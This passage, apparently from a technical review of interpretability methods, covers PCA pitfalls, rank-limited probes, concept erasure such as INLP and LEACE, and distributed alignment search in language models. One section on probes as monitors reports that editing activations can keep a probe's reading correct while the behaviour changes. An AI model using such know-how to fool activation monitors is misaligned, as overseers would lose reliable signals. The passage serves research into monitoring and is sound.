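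For the low-rank test, Chaudhury took the singular value decomposition of the Instruct model's states over all tokens and examples, and copied only the four leading components into the base model. At layer 9 the average effect was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full states. According to the text, these components hold about 15% of the variance, which would make the other 85% irrelevant to the effect.

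That share is uncertain because the table with the result lists a "variance ratio" of 0.986, and the paper doesn't explain why the two figures differ. If the four components hold nearly all of the variance, it is much less surprising that they reproduce nearly all of the effect. The method description also doesn't include centring the activations, so the leading directions may largely reflect the average activation or a few very large coordinates.

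Response length could also distort the measure. The log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and Chaudhury describes no correction for length. Replacing a whole state with a rank-4 approximation could make every token less likely, which would lower the score of a long response more than that of a short one. The margin would then shift for reasons unrelated to preference. Results for ordinary text, or for four random directions, would help to rule this out. Chaudhury instead replaced the activations with noise in one control and, in another, copied a model's own states back into it, which must have no effect.

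Chaudhury acknowledges that the evidence comes from one model family and part of one dataset. It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from preference tuning, because the paper describes the Instruct model as the product of supervised fine-tuning. A rank-4 version of these states was enough to reproduce one measure, but without a removal test, we don't know whether the four directions were necessary. Decomposing the differences between the states for preferred and rejected responses would have been a more direct way to look for them. Chaudhury did patch these differences at full rank, which also raised the margin.

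### Huge coordinates, special positions and rare tokens

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that the first principal component held 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten language models it studied. This happens because a few coordinates take huge values at a few tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that once such an activation vector appears, it keeps nearly the same direction in later layers and on different inputs. The first component then mostly separates a few special tokens from all the others.

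A few tokens with very large values along one coordinate can account for most of the variance in a model's activations. Suppose one token in a hundred has the value 1,000 along one coordinate and the rest have 0. The variance along that coordinate is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900. If the 767 other coordinates have a variance of 1 each, that coordinate accounts for 93% of the total.

The special token is often the first in the text. When *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* left out the first position, the leading component's share fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%, so leaving out one position is not always enough. The share also varies by layer. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 93 to 94% at layers 3 and 12, and 11% at the last layer.

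The share of variance explained is therefore a poor guide to quality. A sparse autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. A rule such as "keep 99% of the variance" could likewise stop after a single component unrelated to the task.

The safest remedy is to collect activations only from the token position under study. If the analysis needs many positions, one can drop the few activations with extreme norms. A third option, which *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses for its autoencoders, is to subtract the first component, analyse what is left, and add the component back before the model continues.

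Rare tokens can also enter the leading components. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) examined ten components chosen to control sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, and listed the tokens whose logits each direction raises most. One end of the directions raised the logits of analytical words such as "rationale". The other end raised those of words of agreement, such as "indeed", and of rare code fragments, such as "MockMvc", that have no clear link to agreement. Listing the top tokens is a quick check, but it only shows a direction's immediate effect on the output.

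### Damage to everything, and compensation

Removing the leading components can hurt performance on a task because it damages the model's performance in general. In a worked example in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the first component at layer 12 stripped an answer of its usual format, and removing the first three made the model write a justification for each option of a multiple-choice question. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) removed components to protect text classifiers against manipulated inputs. In BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, removing more than the first component markedly lowered accuracy on normal inputs. Qwen2.5's accuracy was 91.16% with up to three components removed and 87.64% with more removed.

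A drop in task performance is evidence about the task only if the model still does well on unrelated text. Ablating large components does not always cause general damage, though. In Quemy's experiments, GPT-2 tolerated the loss of variation along its two largest final-layer directions.

Compensation by later layers, known as self-repair, causes the opposite error by making an important direction look unimportant when it is removed. Ahmad and colleagues studied self-repair in four models that judged statements as true or false. One or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect. When the researchers varied the signal strength at these neurons, the contributions of 68 out of 81 later directions changed reliably with it, and 52 of those contributions moved opposite to the signal. The contribution of one neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then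 reversed the main signal.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that such "counterweights" oppose the signal in the intact model, and that ablating the signal stops this opposition. If a direction adds 5 to the logit difference and a counterweight responds by subtracting 2, removing the direction also removes the subtraction, so the total falls by 3 instead of 5. The researchers selected directions that write words about truth or falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may be different elsewhere in the network. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that layers correct one another several times on nearly every token without any ablation, which supports the idea that opposition is normal.

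Later layers can also write a removed direction back into the residual stream. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) guards against this by removing one direction, fitted at layer 40, at all 80 layers. The behaviour under study, "derailing", fell from 21 to 9 of 50 test items, and from 23 to 5 when the training and test items were swapped. Removing a random direction also affected the model, changing the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 answers in the two splits, but it preserved the behaviour. Because the direction is removed at every layer, the result does not identify a specific site.

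*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup components by measuring how much each attention head matters, both in the intact model and after another component is ablated. A head that matters only after the other ablation is a candidate backup. The same comparison would work for subspaces.

### Waves from smooth data

Principal components of smoothly varying data often look like waves, even when nothing in the data oscillates. The reason is that the components depend only on how similar the states are to one another. Take four states, one for each season, and let the inner product be 1 between a state and itself, 0.5 between neighbouring seasons and 0 between opposite ones. After centring, the two components are equally large, and the seasons have the coordinates

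$$(1, 0, -1, 0) \quad \text{and} \quad (0, 1, 0, -1),$$

up to scale. These are a cosine and a sine sampled at four points, so a plot shows the seasons evenly spaced around a circle. We assumed only that neighbours are similar.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proves a general version for word vectors. The components are waves if how often two words occur together depends only on the distance between them, such as the number of months between two month names. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries and recovers the known circle of months. The circle could therefore be a by-product of the model's training text. The model may still compute with the circle, but establishing that requires an intervention.

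States that drift slowly with time or token position produce similar wave-like patterns. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses this problem in recordings of brain activity. It is a commentary on a paper by Shinn, which calls the patterns phantom oscillations. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) explains that each component in such patterns has its own frequency, and that components with lower frequencies explain more variance. It argues that its own network, trained on the properties of atomic nuclei, is different because the leading components separate even from odd proton numbers. That pattern alternates at every step, whereas smoothness alone would favour slow waves.

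### Dividing the whole space without labels

PCA orders directions by variance, using unlabelled activations. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) introduces neighbour distance minimisation, which also needs no labels but divides the space into perpendicular subspaces that are as independent of one another as possible.

The method relies on many variables taking only one value at a time. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "a". Suppose a plane holds one such variable, with a separate direction for each value, and a perpendicular axis holds another variable. The activations fall on a few lines when projected onto that plane, so each has close neighbours. If the plane instead mixes the two variables, the projected activations spread out and their neighbours are further away.

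The method learns a rotation of the space and divides the rotated coordinates into blocks. Within each block, it finds each state's nearest neighbour and adjusts the rotation to reduce the distance between them. During training it also estimates the mutual information between blocks, which measures how much information one gives about the other. It merges pairs of blocks whose mutual information is above a threshold and stops when no such pair remains. The procedure therefore determines the sizes of the subspaces, although they depend on the threshold. In a toy network with 40 features in 12 dimensions, the method recovered the two underlying groups of features almost perfectly.

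Huang and Hahn tested the method in GPT-2 small on five pieces of information whose role is known from earlier work, such as the previous token or the starting year in a date comparison. They patched each subspace separately and used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effects were. It is 0 when the effects are spread evenly and close to 1 when one subspace has nearly all the effect, and they regard values above 0.6 as satisfactory. The method's average was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for clusters of sparse-autoencoder features, 0.38 and 0.32 for two versions of PCA, and 0.21 for random subspaces. The 0.71 comes from the settings that scored best on this same test, so it may be somewhat too high.

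Qwen2.5-1.5B was given prompts that state something false, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then ask about it. The model repeated the prompt's answer about 60% of the time. Patching a 256-dimensional subspace from a prompt with an invented name raised this rate to 100%, as if the model had lost its knowledge of Planck. Patching the same subspace from a prompt that disrupted only the copying did not change the rate of correct answers. Patching a different, 64-dimensional subspace affected only the copying.

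These subspaces are far from minimal. The search starts from blocks of at least 32 dimensions and only merges them, so a variable with few values, such as sentiment, ends up in a block with many more dimensions than it needs. Huang and Hahn also found no clear interpretation for some of the small subspaces. Finding the few dimensions in a block that carry a particular variable requires a further search using labels or interventions.

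## Rank-limited probes and concept erasure

A researcher who has labels for a variable can search directly for the few dimensions that carry it. One way is to train a probe on only *k* numbers from each activation and lower *k* until the probe becomes less accurate.

### Lowering the rank of a probe

A rank-limited probe multiplies the state *h* by a matrix with *k* rows and predicts the variable from the *k* resulting numbers. Gradient descent trains the matrix and the predictor together but can't adjust *k*, so the researcher trains a separate probe for each value of *k*. Let *S* be the held-out accuracy of an unrestricted probe and $S_k$ the held-out accuracy of the probe with *k* dimensions. The researcher chooses the smallest *k* for which $S - S_k \le \alpha$, where *α* is the largest acceptable loss of accuracy.

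Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, applied this to BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words and has 768-dimensional states. Their predictor was a small neural network, and they allowed a loss of 5 percentage points. They tried every *k* from 1 to 32, then 64, 128 and so on. For comparison, they ran a control task, which replaces the linguistic labels with arbitrary ones. The ranges below cover five layers.

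| Variable | Dimensions, real labels | Accuracy | Dimensions, arbitrary labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 4–10 | 81–88% | 26–256 | 68–80% |
| Type of grammatical relation (45 labels) | 5–6 | 83–90% | 24–256 | 20–47% |
| Which word another word depends on | 13–20 | 60–81% | 7–12 | 65–80% |

The first two variables needed far fewer dimensions than arbitrary labels did. The third did not, and Hernandez and Andreas attribute this to its arbitrary version, which had only three labels and was too easy. A low number of dimensions can also mean that the probe learned almost nothing, because the tolerance is relative to the best accuracy at that layer. In an untrained BERT, the same three-label task needed only one or two dimensions, but the accuracy was 30 to 37%, about the same as guessing.

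A linear classifier could read the part-of-speech subspaces almost as well as the neural network. At layer 8, with seven dimensions, it reached 87% accuracy, compared with the network's 88%. The subspaces did not align with individual neurons. When Hernandez and Andreas kept whole neurons instead of arbitrary directions, they needed more than half of the 768 neurons, although their greedy search may have missed a smaller set.

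A probe can need fewer dimensions than the variable occupies. Suppose a variable has four values, whose states lie at the corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) of a square. Along the direction (2, 1), before scaling it to unit length, the corners have the coordinates 3, 1, −1 and −3, so one dimension distinguishes all four values. The perpendicular direction (−1, 2) also distinguishes them, with the coordinates 1, −3, 3 and −1. If the probe finds one of these directions and the researcher removes it, the variable is still fully decodable from the other. Noise makes the values harder to distinguish in one dimension, since adjacent points are only 0.9 apart along (2, 1) after scaling, while the closest corners in the plane are 2 apart. The number of dimensions a rank-limited probe needs therefore depends on the noise as well as on the tolerance.

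### Three dimensions and subject-verb agreement

Hernandez and Andreas tested whether BERT uses these subspaces. They searched for the smallest subspace that distinguishes verb forms and the smallest that distinguishes noun forms, and found one with three dimensions for verbs and one with four for nouns. They then masked either the verb or its subject in sentences such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay", and had BERT fill in the missing word after they removed each subspace in turn from its final layer at the masked position.

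Removing the verb subspace weakened BERT's preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject, but had little effect on its choice between "author" and "authors". Removing the noun subspace did the reverse, so each ablation serves as a control for the other. Without the verb subspace, BERT still predicted verbs in the right place, and their total probability there fell only from 0.54 to 0.50.

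These results show that a probe can find directions that a model uses, at least at this site. The final layer is a favourable place to look because BERT computes its word scores directly from it. The test was also small, with three groups of 13 sentences in four versions each.

### The central subspace

Statisticians define the target of this kind of search without reference to any particular probe. Let *Z* be the variable and let the columns of *P* span a subspace. The subspace is sufficient if *Z* is independent of the activation once we know the coordinates $P^\top h$:

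$$Z \perp h \mid P^\top h.$$

A subspace is sufficient for a variable *Z* if, once the activation's projection onto it is known, the rest of the activation adds nothing to a prediction of *Z*, however flexible the predictor. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction via Generalized Stein's Lemma* (Tian, 2026) defines the central subspace as the intersection of all sufficient subspaces. When this intersection is itself sufficient, it is the smallest subspace that keeps all the information the activation has about *Z*.

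The square shows that the intersection of sufficient subspaces can fail to be sufficient. Without noise, the lines along (2, 1) and (−1, 2) are both sufficient, but they meet only at the origin, which contains no information. If we add Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction, neither line is sufficient, and the central subspace is the whole plane. Activations that spread out in this way have a well-defined central subspace. That subspace still describes only what can be decoded from the activations, because its definition doesn't involve the model's output.

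Sliced inverse regression is the simplest way to estimate the central subspace. It averages the activations for each value of the variable, instead of predicting the variable from the activations:

1. Subtract the average activation and multiply by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This step, called whitening, makes the variance 1 in every direction.
2. Sort the inputs by the variable and divide them into slices. Each class forms one slice, while a continuous variable such as a birth year could have one slice per decade.
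3. Average the whitened activations within each slice.
4. Find the principal components of these averages, giving each slice a weight equal to its share of the inputs, and keep the components whose variance is clearly above zero.
5. Multiply the remaining directions by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ to return to the original coordinates.

For two classes, the result is the direction $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, which is the difference of means with the high-variance directions scaled down. This helps in the earlier example with 25 unmatched inputs per class, where sampling noise of about 2.8 along *x* was larger than the true difference of 2 along *y*. Dividing each by its variance (100 along *x*, 1 along *y*) gives 0.028 and 2, so the estimate points almost exactly along *y*.

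The method has two weaknesses that matter for language models. Tian notes that inverting the covariance matrix is unstable unless there are many more inputs than dimensions. For a 4,096-dimensional state, that matrix has over 8 million distinct entries to estimate. The method also assumes that the average activation, given the coordinates in the central subspace, is a linear function of those coordinates. This assumption holds for normally distributed data but often fails for skewed or clustered data.

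Sliced inverse regression also misses variables that don't shift the average activation. Suppose a coordinate takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often and the variable is its square. The slice where the variable is 4 contains −2 and 2, and the slice where it is 1 contains −1 and 1. Both slices average 0, so the method finds nothing, even though this one coordinate determines the variable.

### Erasing a variable by repeated projection

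Concept erasure changes activations as little as possible while preventing a classifier from predicting a variable from them. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier, removes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats this on what is left until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.

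INLP can remove more than necessary. Suppose the state is (*y* + *e*, *y*), where *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability and *e* is independent noise with variance 1. The first classifier can predict *y* exactly from the second coordinate, so INLP removes that coordinate. The first coordinate still predicts *y* better than chance, so the second round removes it too. This erases the whole state, including *e*, which is unrelated to *y*.

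Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, which represents each word by a fixed vector. Initially, a linear classifier could perfectly separate words with male associations from words with female associations. After 35 rounds of INLP, linear accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%, so the vectors still carried gender information that linear classifiers couldn't read.

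The number of INLP rounds is a poor measure of a variable's dimension. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed only the direction between class averages, and this protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. It also changed the rest of the space less, judging by the nearest neighbours of random words. Hernandez and Andreas saw a similar difference in BERT. When they removed verb information with INLP, the total probability of verbs in the verb's position fell from 0.54 to 0.38, compared with 0.50 when they removed a smaller subspace.

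### LEACE and the k − 1 bound

A single projection can be enough because linear classifiers depend on class averages. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that if every class has the same average activation, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, and that the converse also holds. The result applies to losses that are convex in the prediction, such as the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers.

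One direction of the proof assumes that all classes have the same average activation. By Jensen's inequality, a convex loss averaged over a class is at least the loss at the class's average prediction. For a linear classifier, that average prediction is the prediction for the average activation, which is the same for every class. The classifier therefore does no better than giving that one prediction for every input. In the other direction, if the averages differ, a classifier can get a lower cross-entropy than the best constant guess by giving a small weight to the difference.

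The result does not extend to accuracy. For example, if class A always has state 0, and class B has state 1 three times out of four and −3 otherwise, both classes average 0. If the classes are equally common, a threshold at 0.5 classifies 87.5% of inputs correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. The AUROC in this example is 75%, compared with 50% for an uninformative score.

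LEACE makes the class averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations. It whitens the activations, removes the subspace spanned by the differences between class averages, and reverses the whitening. For two classes with $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, this amounts to

$$h \rightarrow h - \delta\, \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \bar h)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}.$$

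The fraction estimates how much of the class difference is present in *h*, and LEACE subtracts that much of *δ*. In the example with the state (*y* + *e*, *y*), *δ* points along (1, 1). LEACE takes *y* from the second coordinate and subtracts it from both, which leaves (*e*, 0). Removing the direction (1, 1) by ordinary projection leaves (*e*/2, −*e*/2). Both methods make the class averages equal, but the mean squared change is 2 for LEACE and 2.5 for ordinary projection.

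The theorem limits the number of dimensions that erasure has to remove. Let *k* now be the number of classes, and let class *j* have the average activation $\mu_j$ and make up a share $p_j$ of the inputs. A projection makes the averages coincide only if it removes every difference $\mu_j - \bar h$. There are *k* of these differences, but

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j(\mu_j - \bar h) = \bar h - \bar h = 0,$$

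so each one is a combination of the others. Together they span at most *k* − 1 dimensions.

For example, suppose three equally common classes have the averages (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The overall average is (1, 1, 1), and the differences from it are (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). These differences add up to zero and span a plane. Removing that plane moves all three averages to (1, 1, 1), so two dimensions are enough. If the three averages were on one line, as they might be for "small", "medium" and "large", one dimension would be enough.

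For 45 parts of speech, the bound is 44 dimensions, while the rank-limited probes in BERT needed only 4 to 10. The numbers can differ because a probe only has to tell the classes apart, whereas erasure has to remove every difference between their averages. In the square, for example, one dimension is enough to read the variable, but erasing it takes two.

The bound applies only to linear classifiers, and the later layers of a network are not linear. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer, which also removes information about the variable that later layers write back. They call this procedure concept scrubbing. Another erasure method, SPLINCE, also preserves the covariance between the activations and a task label, according to *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE, which fixes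 the rank in advance and optimizes a projection against a classifier trained to recover the variable.

### Why a model may not use what a probe can read

For a single numerical variable, the best linear probe has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}c$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $c$ is the covariance between the activation and the variable. This formula doesn't depend on how later layers respond, so the model may not use the probe's direction.

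A probe can compute the day of the year from traces of the words in a date, just as it can compute a carry from the digits being added. In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) fitted such a probe to an untrained Pythia-1.4B, which could not have learned to reason about dates. The probe still reached an $R^2$ of 0.956.

Ablating a probe's direction can also fail to remove the variable. In the state (*y* + *e*, *y*), the best classifier uses only the second coordinate, but *y* also shifts the first. If later layers used only the first coordinate, ablating the second would have no effect on the output, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use *y* at this site.

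### The study of date reasoning

In their main experiment, published in May 2026, Fadnavis and colleagues used questions such as how many days there are between March 15th and June 22nd. Their probe predicted the sine and cosine of the day's position on a yearly circle, which places 31 December next to 1 January. In Gemma 2 2B, a 2024 model with 2,304-dimensional states, the probe had an $R^2$ of 0.981 at layer 1. Ablating the probe's directions lowered the model's accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, from 42%. This is within the range for ablating random four-dimensional subspaces, which lowered accuracy by 0.04 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.94.

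They then trained a subspace at the same layer with a variant of distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions from the effect of intervening on them. Ablating four such directions reduced accuracy to zero. The result was similar in three other models from 2024:

| Model | Layer | Accuracy before ablation | After ablating 4 DAS dimensions | Average loss for random subspaces (points) |
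|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0 | 44% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 | 42% | 0% | 0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 51% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 | 51% | 6% | 0.00 |

Fadnavis and colleagues compared the two subspaces by averaging the principal angles between them, and they call this average the readout-mediator angle. The readout is the probe's subspace, and the mediator is the subspace whose ablation destroys performance. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each further angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The average is 0° for identical subspaces and 90° for perpendicular ones.

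Two random subspaces of rank *k* in *d* dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. The squared cosines of their principal angles average *k*/*d*, so a typical angle is

$$\arccos\sqrt{k/d}.$$

For random subspaces with *d* = 2,304, the angle is 88.3° at *k* = 2 and 87.6° at *k* = 4. The measured angles in Gemma 2 2B were 88.3° and 87.9°, so the probe's subspace was no closer to the DAS subspace than a random one would be. The ablation is still needed to show that the model doesn't use the probe's directions, because a model could use two perpendicular subspaces.

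In Gemma 2 2B, the pattern also appeared on two simpler tasks. For single-digit addition, ablating the DAS subspace reduced accuracy from 100% to 32%, while ablating the probe's subspace had no effect. For moving along a number line, ablating the DAS subspace reduced accuracy from 20% to 0%, while ablating the probe's subspace raised it by 6 points. The angles were 88.1° and 88.4°. These tests used only 25 and 60 prompts, respectively.

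The lack of an effect from ablating the probe's directions is weaker evidence than it appears. At rank 4, the ablation removed about 3% of the activation's length, less than the 4% for a random subspace, so much of the date information may have remained. Erasure methods are a better test. INLP at rank 4 did not reduce accuracy, and LEACE raised it by one point. Removing the four leading principal components lowered accuracy by 18.5 points, as did mean projection, which removes the direction between class averages. The effect therefore depends on the erasure method, and some directions related to the date may affect the answer.

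What the four DAS directions carry is also uncertain. Standard DAS learns from patches, but Fadnavis and colleagues trained their version by setting the subspace to zero. They describe the search as maximising the effect of ablation, although their pseudocode minimises the loss on the correct answer. If the search looked for damage, the subspace it found doesn't necessarily hold the duration or the dates. Ablating the subspace removed 19% of the activation's length, and afterwards none of the model's answers began with a readable number, so the ablation may have disrupted the form of the answer instead of the calculation.

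However, the same ablation left accuracy at 100% on 160 addition and counting prompts, and lowered it from 37.5% to 27.5% on 80 prompts that involved taking items away. On date questions with a different wording, it lowered accuracy from 17.5% to 8.5%, a much smaller loss than on the original wording. The subspace therefore matters for date questions in particular, but part of its effect depends on how they are phrased.

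### What probes are still good for

A monitor can work even if the model never uses the direction being read, as long as the reading tracks the behaviour of concern on the inputs the monitor will encounter. The risk is that the reading stops tracking the behaviour. Fadnavis and colleagues demonstrated this failure by changing activations within the DAS subspace while keeping the probe's reading close to the correct date. They edited the activations directly, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen with ordinary inputs.

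They also tried a monitor that measures how far the activations at date tokens lie from a subspace fitted to typical date activations. On 979 questions about dates in synthetic and real medical texts, it flagged wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.63. The entropy of the model's ten most likely next tokens, a simple measure of its uncertainty, reached 0.67, a difference within sampling error. A monitor that uses activations should therefore be compared with one that uses only the output.

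Probes also help choose where to intervene. If a flexible probe with plenty of training data can't recover a variable at a site, an intervention there is unlikely to find a subspace that carries it. Where a probe succeeds, its subspace is a candidate for ablation or patching that takes little compute to find. The directions between class averages are worth testing too, because the probe's weights may not line up with the directions along which the variable changes the activation.

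## Learning the subspace by intervention: distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses interventions to find the subspace. It patches a candidate subspace, compares the model's answer with the one the causal model predicts, and adjusts the subspace to reduce the difference. Principal components, class averages and probes give a subspace based on the activations alone, so a separate intervention is needed to test whether the model uses it. Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS in 2023 to replace trial-and-error searches over groups of neurons.

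### The algorithm

The researcher chooses a causal model, one of its variables, a site and a number of dimensions *k*. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Take a base input and a source input. Use the causal model to work out *y*\*, the answer to the base input if the variable had its value from the source.
2. Run the network on both inputs to get the states $h_b$ and $h_s$ at the site.
3. Multiply both states by an orthogonal matrix *R*, which rotates the space and preserves lengths and angles.
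4. Replace the first *k* coordinates of $Rh_b$ with those of $Rh_s$.
5. Rotate the result back with $R^{-1}$ and run the rest of the network from there.
6. Compute the cross-entropy loss $-\log p(y^*)$, where $p(y^*)$ is the probability that the network now gives to the predicted answer.
7. Adjust *R* by a small step of gradient descent, leaving the network's own weights frozen.

With the first *k* rows of *R* as the columns of *P*, steps 3 to 5 give the usual patch, $h_b + PP^\top(h_s - h_b)$. For a single direction *a*, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) writes the search as

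$$\min_a \; -\sum_{(b,\,s)} \log p\big(y_s \mid h_b + aa^\top(h_s - h_b)\big),$$

where $y_s$ is the source's answer. The study uses such directions to test whether one that works for one grammatical construction also works for another.

Researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on held-out pairs, but they can't train on it directly. IIA counts correct answers, so a tiny change in *R* usually leaves it unchanged, and gradient descent gets no useful gradient. They train on the cross-entropy instead because it changes smoothly with *R*.

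### The 20-degree example

In the AND network of Geiger and colleagues, the two hidden neurons hold the input bits rotated by 20 degrees. The output is $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$, and a positive value means "true". The variable is again the first bit, with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Replacing the first neuron's base value with its source value gives an output of −0.26, which means "false", but the causal model predicts "true".

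Rotating both states by −20 degrees undoes the rotation in the weights and recovers the inputs. Swapping the first coordinate then turns the base into (1, 1), and rotating back gives an output of 0.08, so the network's answer is "true".

DAS has to learn this angle from the answers. In two dimensions, the angle between the patched direction and the first neuron's axis is the only number it has to learn. The table shows the output for four angles. The middle columns show two pairs for which the causal model predicts "true", and the last column gives the IIA over all 16 combinations of base and source.

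| Angle | Base (0, 1), source (1, 1) | Base (0, 1), source (1, 0) | IIA over 16 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (first neuron) | −0.26 | 0.08 | 94% |
| 20° (first bit) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 100% |
| 32.5° | 0.15 | −0.15 | 88% |
| 45° (direction the output reads) | 0.08 | −0.52 | 75% |

If the search were trained only on the pair with source (1, 1), it would settle at 32.5°, where the output is highest. Adding the pair with source (1, 0) rules out that angle. The base and source in this pair both have the answer "false", but combining the source's first bit with the base's second bit should give "true". The 45° direction also fails on this pair because patching along it always reproduces the source's output.

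An IIA of 75% is no better than that of a patch that changes nothing, since the causal model predicts a change of answer for only four of the 16 pairs. Every angle between about 14° and 23° gives 100%, so a perfect score doesn't determine the direction exactly.

### The orthogonal matrix and the cost of training

An ordinary gradient step on the entries of *R* would make it non-orthogonal. PyTorch avoids this by computing *R* as the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix, as *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) describes. A skew-symmetric matrix changes sign when you swap its rows and columns. Its exponential is always a rotation, so *R* stays orthogonal however gradient descent changes the matrix's free entries. In two dimensions, the matrix has one free entry *t*, and its exponential is the rotation by the angle *t*.

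A rotation matrix in *n* dimensions has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 free parameters, or about 8.4 million for a 4,096-dimensional state. Most of them are redundant because the patch depends only on the subspace, not on the choice of axes inside or outside it. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark that tests whether methods can separate a model's representations of different attributes, therefore learns only the *k* perpendicular vectors that span the subspace. *MIB* (2025) does the same. For *k* = 4 and *n* = 4,096, this takes 16,384 numbers.

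A single search can take little compute. Geiger and colleagues ran each search in less than ten minutes on one consumer graphics card, using 640,000 training pairs for a small network and 10,000 to 24,000 for BERT. However, the size of a full rotation limited them to one token position in BERT.

The method takes a lot of compute because the search is repeated for each combination of settings. Twelve layers, five positions, six values of *k* and three random starts make 1,080 searches, which would take 180 hours at ten minutes each. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trains separately for each subspace size, with 10,000 training pairs. Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the subspace size together with the rotation, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) also learns a mask over the rotated coordinates.

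On more recent hardware, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS at every region of a sentence and every second layer, for many tasks in models of up to a billion parameters. The median time for one task in one model was 0.6 hours.

### Equality and entailment

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on two tasks with obvious step-by-step solutions. In hierarchical equality, the input is two pairs of objects, (*w*, *x*) and (*y*, *z*), and the answer is "true" if the objects are equal in both pairs or in neither. They trained a three-layer network on random vectors until it made no errors on new ones. The causal model computes whether *w* equals *x* and whether *y* equals *z*, then compares the two results.

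The other task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car". Negation reverses the relation, so "not playing sitars" doesn't entail "not playing instruments". Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model to solve this task perfectly. Their causal model has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation.

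| Variables | Site | Dimensions per variable | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations | Layer 1, 16 neurons | 1, 2, 8 | 88%, 97%, 100% |
| Both equality relations | Layer 1, 32 neurons | 2, 4, 16 | 93%, 97%, 99% |
| Word entailment and negation | BERT layer 9, 768 dimensions | 64, 128, 256 | 96%, 99%, 100% |

These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs. The perfect score for equality also used the entire layer, with eight dimensions per relation. Two dimensions per relation gave 97%, so most of the effect fit into a quarter of the layer.

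Neurons were poor candidates for the subspace. For both equality relations in layer 1, the best groups of adjacent neurons reached 60%, and the neuron-aligned approximation of the learned rotation reached 73%. The site also mattered, since by layer 3 DAS scored about 50%, which is chance, perhaps because the network had already combined the two relations into an answer.

### Does the subspace hold a relation or two words?

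A subspace that holds two words would also pass the entailment test. Suppose the base words are "taxi" and "car", and the source words are "instruments" and "sitars". Copying both source words into the base run changes the relation from entailment to non-entailment, just as copying a single yes-or-no variable would. The predicted answer is the same either way, so IIA can't distinguish the two kinds of subspace.

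Geiger and colleagues therefore searched inside the subspaces they had found. They froze the first rotation and trained a second one on its output, looking for a subspace half the size that carried the identity of a single word or object. In BERT's entailment subspace, this second search reached 97 to 98%. They concluded that the apparent entailment variable was a "data structure" holding the two words. The network would then have to compare the words later.

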